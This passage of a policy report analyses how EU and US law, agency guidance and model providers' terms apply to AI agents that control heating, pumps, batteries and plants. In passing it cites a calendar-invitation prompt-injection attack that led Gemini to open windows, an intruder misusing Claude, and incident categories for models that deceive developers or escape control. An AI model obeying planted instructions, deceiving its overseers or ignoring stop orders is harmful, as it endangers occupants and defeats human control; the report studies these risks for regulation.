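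The complaint about clarity was fair. The Act had left "safety function" undefined, and a cautious lawyer could have told a thermostat maker to treat a comfort feature as high-risk. The Commission's broad reading of the product route's other condition is also a reason to define "safety component" narrowly. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an independent body if it follows official standards, but the Commission still counts such products as needing third-party assessment. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) points out that this captures more systems than businesses may have assumed. A loose definition of a safety component would therefore have brought in many harmless products.

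Civil-society groups attacked the wider Digital Omnibus package as a rollback of digital rights when the European Commission first proposed it in November 2025, but their main concern was privacy law. For physical equipment, one objection is that the purpose test lets the provider decide whether a feature counts as a safety component. The same code that slows a pump when pressure rises could be described in the brochure as protection or as automation. The Commission acknowledges in its comparison of the tests that the provider has a high degree of control over the purpose test and less over the failure test.

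The failure test is a good reply to this objection, but it weakens the argument for the amendment. A provider relying on the exclusion must still analyse how its system could fail and whom that could hurt, which is the difficult part of the work. The amendment therefore saves effort only for obviously harmless systems. For an agent with many tools, the analysis may be nearly impossible, because it would have to cover every device the agent can reach.

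Delay is a stronger objection. The infrastructure rules will start 16 months later than planned and the product rules a year later, while companies are already selling agents that control cooling plants and building equipment. The legislators had a practical defence, since providers can't follow standards that don't exist. But in the meantime they could have asked for simple measures that don't depend on those standards, such as logs of every command and a limit the agent can't change.

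### Security duties for products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. Makers must design these products securely, ship them with safe default settings, protect them from unauthorised access and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. Since September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The other main duties start in December 2027. Home assistants and smart door locks are listed as important products, which face stricter assessment.

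The duty on default settings would suit MCP servers for building equipment. A commercial server that lets any connected model write to every relay on installation would be hard to defend, while one that starts in read-only mode would be much easier to defend. The author of a free package usually has no such duty, because the law exempts open-source software supplied non-commercially. The law covers a cloud service only if a product needs it for one of its functions and the product's maker is responsible for it. The language model behind an agent may therefore fall outside the law even when the law covers the app on the customer's computer.

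Makers are not allowed to sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Gemini's tendency to follow planted instructions, which the calendar-invitation attack exploited, looks like such a vulnerability, and other language models share it. If authorities read this rule literally, it could keep most agents that read outside text and control equipment off the market. They will more likely accept defences that reduce the risk, since the law ties its requirements to a risk assessment. The maker would at least have to show what those defences are.

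A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the two overlap. The AI Act repeats this rule to make it easier to find. Neither law helps much when an authorized agent chooses a bad setpoint.

### Liability after the harm

The new Product Liability Directive applies to that agent, but only after it has caused harm. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new one expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based software, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

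Liability under the directive doesn't require negligence. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how it can foreseeably be used, what other products it is likely to connect to, and the effect of any ability to learn after the sale. This approach suits agents better than a test based on their stated purpose, because a company that sells an agent for connecting to equipment can foresee that customers will connect it to a boiler.

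Suppose an agent sets the heating in a rented flat to 5 °C during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the tenant's furniture. The tenant could claim against the company that sold the agent, and against the maker of a defective component such as the model. The company might argue that the agent did what the landlord asked. The tenant could answer that people are entitled to expect a heating agent to refuse an instruction that will freeze the pipes, or at least to ask first. No court has decided such a case under the new rules.

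If the same accident happened in the office block, the building's owner couldn't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive doesn't cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The owner would have to rely on a contract or on national negligence law. A cleaner who slipped on the ice and broke a wrist could still use the directive.

Proving a defect in a language model is difficult, so the directive allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect in some situations, such as when the company fails to disclose evidence or the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk, its buyer could point to missing logs or poor risk management as a breach of such a requirement. The tenant with the flooded flat can't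 do this, because an agent that only optimises the heating doesn't have to meet those requirements.

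## Rules outside the EU: Montana's statute, agency guidance and model providers' terms

Under the EU's AI Act, an agent that runs a water utility's pumps to save electricity can fall outside the strict requirements, partly because it wasn't built to protect people. A Montana law applies if an AI system controls the pumps, whatever its supplier sold it to do. That test fits the agent much better, but the law requires very little of the utility. In other US states, an owner who connects an agent to equipment mostly faces the ordinary rules for that equipment, voluntary guidance about AI, and the model provider's terms.

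### Control of a facility as the trigger

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits government. State and local authorities may restrict the lawful use of computers, software and networks only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana was the first state to enact such a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, less than three months after its introduction (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025).

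One section of the Act places a duty on private companies as well as public bodies. If a facility on the state's critical infrastructure list is "controlled in whole or in part by a critical artificial intelligence system", the deployer, meaning anyone who uses the system, must develop a risk management policy.

The list comes from the state's trespass law, Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), and includes power plants, substations, water treatment works, pump stations, dams, chemical plants and pipelines. Because its purpose was to keep intruders out, it also includes prisons and broadcast transmitters. It doesn't mention office blocks, research laboratories or data centres. The Act therefore doesn't cover the agent that cooled the third floor of an office, though it could cover the same agent if it ran the heating in a prison.

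Montana's trigger depends on what the agent can change at the plant, which an engineer can check. A test that requires a physical body would miss an agent at a pump station, because the pump, the controller and the model are separate products and none of them is a robot. A test based on protective purpose would also miss it if the supplier sold it to cut the electricity bill. Because Montana's trigger includes the words "in part", an agent that adjusts one setpoint still counts as controlling part of the facility, even though the ordinary controller operates the valve. The trigger works the same way whether the model runs on site or abroad, and whether it follows the owner's instructions or an attacker's.

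The Act's definition of "critical" AI may narrow this duty. A system is critical only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and the Act doesn't define "consequential decision". The ordinary meaning would cover shutting off a town's water, but Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Montana's list of exempt technologies, from spell-checkers to firewalls, closely resembles Colorado's. If a court also adopted Colorado's meaning, a decision about a valve would not count, and the duty would hardly ever apply to infrastructure. A utility could argue for this reading, but a court would probably reject it because it would make the section pointless.

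Four more exemptions match Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act almost word for word. They cover AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improving finished human work, or detecting patterns in decisions. An agent that only starts a pump on a fixed timetable might qualify as procedural, but one that decides when to pump would not.

The exemption that matters most for agents covers technology that communicates in natural language to give information, make recommendations or generate "other content", provided that an acceptable use policy forbids it from generating unlawful content. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this description when people use them as chatbots. An agent built on the same model goes further when it writes a value to a controller, so the better reading is that the exemption doesn't cover it. However, a supplier could argue that a tool call is also "other content"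 because the model produces it as text.

### From an off switch to a document

The bill that the Montana Legislature first considered was much stricter.

| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that controls a facility in whole or in part | Only "critical" systems, with a long list of exemptions |
| Switching the AI off | The deployer must be able to disable its control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
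| Running without the AI | The deployer must have a fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | The deployer must implement it, review it every year and test it | The deployer must develop it "after deploying the system" |
| Federal plans | Not mentioned | A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance |

The original duty would have suited a software agent well. Disconnecting an agent isn't enough to make a plant safe, because the controller keeps the last setpoint it received. The bill addressed this by also requiring a way to keep operating without the AI and requiring deployers to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt. An annual test would have shown whether staff could still run the plant by hand.

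In the final version, the policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Act also names an "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard". The legislators presumably meant ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. (ISO 4200 gives the dimensions of steel tubes.)

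Montana's Act sets no deadline for writing the policy it requires. If a town gives an agent control of a pump station and the agent drains the storage tank the next day, the town hasn't broken the Act by not yet having a policy. Once the policy exists, the Act doesn't expressly require the town to follow it, test it or show it to anyone. The Act also doesn't specify a regulator or a penalty. A resident with a flooded basement might cite a missing policy as evidence of negligence, and that may be the most practical form of enforcement.

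The provision on federal plans weakens the duty further because it doesn't explicitly require the plan to address AI. A power company could point to a security plan it already keeps under NERC's standards, although a court might expect the plan to have some connection with the agent.

The case for the lighter version is that many utilities are already federally regulated, and a small water district might spend a lot on testing a fallback for a program that only makes small adjustments to a pump's speed. These are good reasons to exempt small systems or credit relevant federal plans, but they don't justify letting a utility consider the risks only after giving an agent control of its pumps.

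The amendment also affects what other authorities in Montana can do. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure among the compelling interests that justify a restriction on computing, but in the final Act the corresponding interest is only ensuring that a facility develops a policy. The list is open-ended, so a state agency could still try to require an independent limit on pumps, but it would have to show that the rule was necessary and that no less restrictive rule would work. The legislature can also change the Act.

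California is again considering an off switch for AI, though not specifically for infrastructure. In an executive order, Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts to consider one but has not yet required one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

### Bills that copy Montana

The states that took up Montana's idea have mostly copied its right to compute without its requirement for a risk management policy covering infrastructure controlled by AI. The *Right to Compute Act* is a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for state lawmakers to adapt. Most of its text matches Montana's law, and Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes the two as nearly identical, but ALEC's version has no section on infrastructure controlled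 by AI. It mentions a risk management policy only as an example of something a government may have a compelling interest in requiring, so a state that adopts the model unchanged doesn't require one.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Compute Act* (2026) followed ALEC's version. The state's House passed it in March, but the bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo also reports a bill in South Dakota and one in Idaho that failed in committee.

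The Ohio General Assembly's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, keeps Montana's duty and improves it. Anyone who operates an AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical facility would have to implement a risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The policy would have to conform to federal regulations and a recognised framework, whereas Montana only requires deployers to consider such a framework. The bill also drops the "consequential decision" test and the exemption for natural-language tools.

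Ohio's remaining exemptions are narrow. One covers systems that can implement "only those decisions previously made by a human decision maker". An agent is exempt if a manager tells it to set a pump to 40 per cent and it can do nothing else. If the manager tells it to cut the electricity bill, the agent has to choose the pump speed itself, so the operator needs a policy. This distinction is sensible because it depends on who chose the physical action.

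The Ohio bill has no penalty either, and it repeats the reference to standard 4200. An amended version left a House committee on 10 June 2026. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* lists no later step.

### What the agencies advise

The guidance that CISA published in December 2025 with Australia's Signals Directorate and seven other agencies is far more detailed than any of these bills. Its firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a model can mislead operators by inventing plausible but false information.

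How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, so the sentence clearly covers a decision to trip a reactor or to restart a press after someone has reached into it. On a narrow reading, it doesn't cover an agent that chooses the reactor's normal temperature, even though a bad choice would make the reactor trip more often and so make an accident more likely.

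Other advice in the document fills part of that gap. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. They warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. But a person in the loop only helps if they have time to think. In one of the acetone-plant set-ups, the agent made a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. An operator who had to approve each one would probably soon do so by habit.

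The agencies also prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system, and the AI system has no standing connection back in. If a water utility sent pump readings to a cloud service every minute through a one-way link, an intruder who took over the service couldn't reach the pumps. The utility's own agent couldn't reach them either, so it could recommend a pump speed, but a person would have to enter it. An owner who follows this advice strictly can't install an MCP server with a tool that writes to the control system, so the guidance is in effect a recommendation against many of the agents that suppliers now offer.

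If AI takes part in control, the agencies want a fallback to manual operation or conventional automation, which is close to the requirement Montana dropped. They advise owners to decide in advance how poor the AI's outputs can get before the plant switches back. They also advise owners to add the AI's new ways of failing to their safety procedures and incident plans, and to keep training staff so they keep the skills to run the equipment themselves.

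Two smaller recommendations would help with problems from earlier cases. Logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Contracts should let the owner decide when AI features are on or off, and require the vendor to disclose signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

The guidance is least specific about agents that write to equipment. Its worked examples cover predictive maintenance, in which the AI reads data and recommends repairs. For AI that changes control logic, it suggests safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and points where a person can intervene, but gives no worked example.

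The document states that it imposes no requirements and that all actions taken under it are voluntary. It could still influence a court's view of what a careful utility would have done, and an insurer or customer could write parts of it into a contract. The US agencies' August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers covers attackers who use AI, not agents that owners install.

The NIST framework that Montana and Ohio refer to is voluntary as well, unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. It applies to any kind of AI and organises risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). An owner can use it to identify a burst pipe as a risk and assign someone to deal with it, but it doesn't limit what an agent may control. NIST's profile for generative AI, from July 2024, lists twelve risks, including invented answers, weak information security and people's over-reliance on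 AI. It has no separate category for commands to physical equipment, so a utility could write a policy that covers every item on the list but doesn't mention its pumps.

The US federal government has shown little sign of imposing mandatory rules on AI models themselves. According to ML Strategies, a June 2026 executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of AI models.

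### What the model providers allow

Model providers can set conditions that no regulator has set. An owner who connects GPT, Claude or Gemini to a boiler has accepted the provider's terms, and the provider can cut off service if the owner breaks them. Providers revise their terms often, so customers need to check the version in force. The table lists the rules most relevant to infrastructure, from versions published between December 2024 and October 2025.

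| Company | Closest rule | A utility's own energy-saving agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review; the areas include critical infrastructure and product safety components | Allowed if a person reviews the high-stakes decisions |
| Anthropic | No help with destroying or disrupting critical infrastructure | Allowed, since the agent isn't meant to disrupt anything |
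| Google | Google Cloud's terms forbid activities in which the service's use or failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or severe damage | Depends on what a failure could do |

OpenAI's 2023 policy banned the management or operation of critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water. The company removed that line in January 2024 when it shortened the policy, then added a weaker rule in October 2025 that requires human review of high-stakes decisions. This resembles the agencies' advice. The customer has to work out which decisions are high-stakes, and these probably include stopping a main pump but not trimming its speed by 2 per cent.

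Anthropic's rule is about sabotage. Its policy also requires review by a qualified person for some high-risk uses in consumer products, in areas such as law, health care, insurance and finance, but running a plant isn't one of them. The company has since released a specification for letting agents operate laboratory and factory equipment, so it clearly doesn't forbid physical control in itself.

Google's general policy on generative AI requires human supervision for automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights, in fields such as employment and housing. The stricter rule in the table comes from the contract for Google Cloud customers. Whether it applies depends on consequences, much like the failure test in EU law. It would rule out connecting Gemini to a gas burner with no independent cut-out, but a reliable cut-out might make the connection acceptable.

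Each rule would be hard to enforce against a customer's agent. OpenAI can see the model's tool calls, but not whether an engineer studied them or just clicked to approve them. Anthropic can train its models to refuse an obvious attack and can scan for one, but a command to stop a pump for maintenance may be worded exactly like a command to cut off a district. Google would have to know what the agent is connected to, and it can't tell from "write 15 to analogValue,1" whether the building is a warehouse or a care home. Taukoor and colleagues' proof about safety filters applies to any provider that sees only the command.

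Intruders have little reason to respect terms of service. The attacker in Monterrey used Claude to break into government networks, which Anthropic's policy forbids, and kept access long enough to complete much of the campaign.

Suspending an account can have a physical side effect that the policies were not designed for. If a provider cuts off an agent that has just switched a pump off, the pump stays off until something else switches it on, and an owner without a fallback could lose water pressure. This is a reason for owners to arrange what the equipment will do when the model stops responding, not for providers to leave dangerous agents running. An unpaid bill or a broken cable could also cut off the model.

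Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models has one of the strictest rules. It bans uses that present a risk of death or bodily harm and relate to operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. But anyone can run these models on their own computer, where Meta can't see the commands or switch the model off. To enforce the ban, Meta would have to learn of a breach from somebody else and then go to court.

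People who live near the plant usually can't enforce any of these terms, because they aren't parties to the contract. In Montana, the terms could even work against them, since an acceptable use policy is one of the conditions for the natural-language exemption. A policy that bans generating unlawful content but doesn't cover how to run a pump safely could help a supplier argue that the only duty the state imposes doesn't apply.

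### Who would have to report the damage?

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Neither law would normally require a report if an agent damaged equipment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds of incident:

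- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The text that CounselStack reproduces sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A burst pipe that ruined an office and caused $200,000 in damage would meet neither condition.

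A disaster large enough to cross the threshold might still not count, because the harm must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. An agent that blacked out a city while following an instruction to save money would have done none of these, because its owner authorised the access and nobody lost control of it in the usual sense. If the agent injured one worker after ignoring an order to stop, the third kind of incident, loss of control, might apply, but the law doesn't define that term.

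The developer may also never find out about the damage. SB 53 places the duty on the company that trained the model, but the damage happens on a customer's site, and the law doesn't require the customer to tell the developer.

New York's RAISE Act carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered some near misses, including a model acting without a user's request in a way that showed an increased risk of such harm. An agent that accessed a pump station's controls when it had only been given a billing task might have met that description. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed the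 Act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, which has no equivalent category for near misses.

Other proposals also focus on developers. A bill in the US House would require them to report serious safety failures and security breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Despite its title, the Louisiana Senate's *Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act* (2026) mostly defined terms related to frontier models and their developers. It failed, according to PRIA's *LA SB474 2026RS* (2026).

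The authorities would learn of some accidents in other ways. US employers must report a worker's death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, whatever caused it. But that report is about the death, and an investigator might never ask whether a language model had changed a setpoint.

A California bill on utilities would have closed much of this gap for electricity and gas. It would have required the state's utilities commission to set standards for utilities' use of AI and allowed it to prohibit a model, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1011 (McNerney)* (2026). Qualified staff would have been able to override the system. A utility would have had 24 hours to report an outage caused by automation and 30 days to explain the root cause, according to LegiPlex's summary of the bill. These duties would have fallen on the company that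 knows what its equipment did, and would have applied to ordinary outages as well as catastrophes. The bill passed three committees, but the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at its author's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

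## What the cases have in common, and whether the missing coverage is a gap

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States already have a reporting duty like the one in the California utilities bill, and makers of industrial robots had safety duties long before anyone connected a language model to a machine. Comparing software agents with robots and vehicles shows which duties are missing, but a missing duty matters only if its absence can lead to harm.

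### Duties on robots and vehicles

In the EU, the maker of a machine must assess its hazards, build in protections and sign a declaration that it meets the legal requirements. Only machines on a special list need third-party assessment, and makers of some listed machines can do the assessment themselves if they follow an official standard, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). The 2006 Machinery Directive applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes. Suppliers usually sell a bare robot arm as "partly completed machinery", with assembly instructions. The company that builds the arm into a working cell then signs the declaration for the whole cell.

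The limits during use come mostly from ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers emergency and protective stops, monitored speed limits, limits on movement, and cybersecurity. It also covers "single point of control", which generally means that while a technician has the controls, no other source, including a software agent, can start the robot. The US version has separate parts for robot makers, the integrators who install robots, and the companies that use them, according to the standards body ANSI.

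If a machine on the market turns out to be dangerous, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require its maker, importer or distributor to tell the authorities immediately. Workplace law separately requires employers to report serious injuries.

Automated vehicles face stricter checks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. The maker must run an audited safety management system and show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent person. The maker must also monitor the vehicles after sale and fit them with a safety data recorder. The draft called for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated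 driving systems*.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards don't yet cover how an automated system should drive. The administration is working on such requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and show it to regulators, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains. In June, Holland & Knight (2026) was uncertain whether the responsible House committee would agree on a bill.

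The United States does have a detailed duty to report crashes, set out by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The regulator has ordered named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was driving at the time or up to 30 seconds before. They must report within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, or a vehicle has to be towed. Most lesser crashes go into a monthly report, and near misses don't have to be reported. A vehicle can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for instance if its braking contributed to another car hitting a wall.

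### The coverage table

The agent rows describe agents that the owner has authorised, under rules in force or already adopted in the EU and the United States.

| | Approval before use | Limits during use | Duty to report an incident | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot | Maker's own assessment; independent check for some listed machines | Stops, guards, limits on speed and movement | Maker, for a dangerous product; employer, for serious injuries | Maker, or whoever substantially modified it; employer |
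| Automated vehicle | Safety case under the UN rules; self-certification in the US | Traffic law; the UN standard of a competent driver | US crash reports; monitoring reports under the UN rules | Maker; owner or operator |
| Building agent | None | Cut-outs, exit-door releases, heating codes; setpoint limits if someone has set them | None specific to the agent | Seller, for injury or damage to private property; otherwise contract and negligence |
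| Battery agent | None | Each battery's own protection; usually nothing for the fleet as a whole | EU: larger energy companies, if a service fails | Seller, for injury or damage to private property; otherwise contract and negligence |
| Computing-load agent | None for the agent; grid rules are coming for the site | Whatever the site's contract or equipment imposes | None specific to a tenant's agent | Mostly contract |
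| Laboratory agent | Biosafety committee approves the project | Stock, volumes, equipment checks, DNA screening | Researcher, for changes to approved genetic work; employer, for serious injuries | Employer, for staff; otherwise mostly contract |
| Industrial agent | None, unless connecting it is a substantial modification | Interlocks and certified safety functions | Employer, for serious injuries; larger EU firms in listed sectors, if a service fails | Employer; seller of a defective product; contract |

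The approval column is nearly empty for agents because approval happens when a product is sold or a machine is completed, and an agent is usually given access years later. This isn't necessarily a gap, since a facilities manager doesn't need approval to change a thermostat either, and a certificate for an agent could be out of date as soon as its supplier changed the model. The lack of approval matters more in a chemical plant, where an agent can add to the demands on the safety functions.

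Every case in the table has some limits during use, and the dependable ones are built into the equipment or come from the material. Limits are weakest where designers assumed that a setting could not cause harm, as with the heating in a care home, or where devices that are safe individually are unsafe together, as with a fleet of batteries. These are gaps, because harm can occur even when everything works and everyone follows the rules.

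Reporting rules cover less than the reporting column suggests. Employers and utilities do not have to say in their reports that a software agent chose the command. A cold floor, a spoiled batch or an extra reactor trip usually produces no report.

Every case is covered by some liability law, because contract and negligence law apply to everyone. The practical difficulty is proving liability, since the AI Act's logging rules won't cover most of these agents.

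In all five agent rows, the important decision was to connect the agent to the equipment. Robot rules give that kind of decision legal consequences. The second part of ISO 10218 covers building a robot into a workplace, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* says its requirements "relate to the integration—not to a specific entity". A factory that buys a robot arm and installs it itself therefore has the integrator's job, including writing the user manual. An office owner who connects a model to the boiler has done something similar, but no rule requires the owner to write down what the combination may do.

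### Would new rules duplicate old ones?

Industry groups have argued that the rules for equipment already cover the AI inside it. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, welcomed the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements because manufacturers would no longer need two conformity assessments. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized firm. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, called the overlap "burdensome double regulation", as quoted in PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. But during the negotiations VDMA said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a complicated halfway solution.

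Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now performs protective functions that guards and people used to, so a failure can kill. The requirements are moving into machinery law rather than disappearing, but how well this answers the objection depends on rules the Commission still has to write, as EUROGIP notes.

Both sides may be overstating what is currently at stake. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. If that's right, few firms would have paid the €600,000, and few workers depend on the AI requirements that moved.

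DIGITALEUROPE and VDMA were discussing AI built into machines, so their argument shouldn't be read as a claim that every agent is already covered. The argument works well for an agent that controls a press with a light curtain or a boiler with a cut-out. These protections work no matter what sends the command, so a second certificate for the agent would add little.

The argument fails where there is no first layer. In recital 5 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council accept that product-safety law can replace requirements of the AI Act where it gives equivalent protection. That is a sensible test for duplication, but a setpoint in a care home doesn't pass it, because the thermostat standard doesn't protect setpoints. The sector approach also needs a sector law. The amendment requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account under seven more articles of the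 EU's aviation law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* shows, but no comparable safety law covers the temperature of an office or jobs in a data centre.

### Should coverage follow effects?

The opposite view is that rules based on whether an agent has a body, or on what it is for, will always miss some agents, so the rules should depend on what an agent can do to the world. This view appears to have no organised advocates comparable to the machinery makers. MLex's *Embodied AI tests limits of current governance frameworks* comes close to this complaint when it says that autonomous AI in robots, vehicles and critical infrastructure creates risks that existing frameworks "were never designed to manage", but that isn't a proposal to regulate by effect. Parts of such an approach already exist in law, in NERC's 15-minute rule, Montana's statute and the EU's failure test.

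This view fits the cases best. It would treat the care home differently from an ordinary office, even though both use the same software, and it would count a fleet of batteries as one large system. It also gives the same result whether an intruder or the utility's own agent stops a pump.

The weakness of an effects rule is that almost all software eventually affects the physical world. Without a boundary, the rule would cover a navigation app that routes thousands of cars and a spreadsheet that a water company uses to decide how much chlorine to order. Applying the rule also requires information that the parties may not have. The model's supplier often can't tell what equipment a command reaches, and an owner may not know how many others are responding to the same price signal.

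Another objection is that if the effect is what matters, it shouldn't make any difference that an agent caused it. New York's minimum temperature for flats, for example, applies whoever or whatever sets the heating. The best reply is that agents change how often and how fast such effects occur. A person could also switch 100,000 batteries with one command, but wouldn't revise the decision every few minutes, overnight, after reading a stranger's web page.

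### Permissions as a safety system

Kundan Kolhe, who builds the AI agent security business at Okta, an identity-management company, thinks the main defence is to control what each agent may do. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026) calls identity and access management for physical equipment "a safety system" rather than IT infrastructure. Instead of a standing password, an agent would get a digital token for each job. Kolhe's example token lists the person responsible, the agent (`maintenance-agent-7`), the system it may contact and the permission `actuator:write`. For physical equipment, Kolhe recommends that tokens expire after 5 to 60 minutes.

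Several of the earlier cases support this. Gemini could open the windows because it could both read calendar invitations and control the flat, and Kolhe argues that permission for the first shouldn't include permission for the second. The BACnet package gives an agent access to the relays as well as the thermostat. A token that names a person would also help an investigator find out who had let the agent in.

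But the token doesn't restrict temperature or pressure. Kolhe imagines an agent at a water plant that must keep the reservoir between two levels, stay below a maximum pressure and call a person outside those bounds, then asks whether a company's authorisation system can express such limits. The sample token can't, because `actuator:write` permits both safe and dangerous values. To enforce the pressure limit, the permission system would have to read the pressure, and it would then be doing the job of an interlock. The token's one-hour expiry also gives limited protection, because the valve stays where the agent left it after the token stops working.

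Van der Laan (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *When Your Agent Has Arms*, arguing that permissions remove dangerous actions but can't detect a dangerous sequence of permitted ones. In the chemical plant simulation, for example, five permitted changes together drained the stripper. The article is a joint publication by Nemko Digital, whose parent company certifies products, and Kyvvu, which sells software for controlling agents.

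The article's remedy is a program that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done and, if necessary, blocks it or refers it to a person. This would improve on that simulation's validator, but the checker would also need live readings from the equipment and would have to predict effects far enough ahead. The weakness both authors describe is real, though they sell something close to the solution they recommend.

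Access control is therefore necessary in every case but rarely sufficient. It can greatly reduce the problem by limiting which equipment an agent can reach, and an owner can introduce it now, without waiting for legislation.

### What an incident record can show

The case for new rules would be easier to judge with a good record of accidents. NHTSA's crash reports show how useful such a record can be. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into Avride, which tests automated cars in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes. All the cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and the only known injury was minor. But the crashes had common features, such as changing lanes into other vehicles. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Without a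 shared record, building owners who each saw one odd fault would have no way to see such a pattern.

The vehicle record has flaws of its own. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, which Consumer Reports criticizes in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. NHTSA warns that totals in some of its charts can exceed the number of crashes because several sources may describe the same one. The reports also don't give a crash rate. Avride said in response to the investigation that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to mileage, but nobody can check this claim without the mileage.

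There is not even a count of incidents involving authorised agents. The two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw mainly on news reports. A burst pipe would appear in them only if someone discovered that an agent had set the temperature and a journalist reported it. The number of such entries therefore depends on press coverage as well as on harm.

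A little arithmetic shows how weak an empty record would be. If *n* harmful events occur and each has a probability *r* of becoming public, the chance that none does is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ,

assuming that the events are independent. With *r* at 1 per cent, a hundred harmful events would leave no public trace 37 per cent of the time. It would take about 300 before complete silence became unlikely, at 5 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure, but for a cold office it could well be lower.

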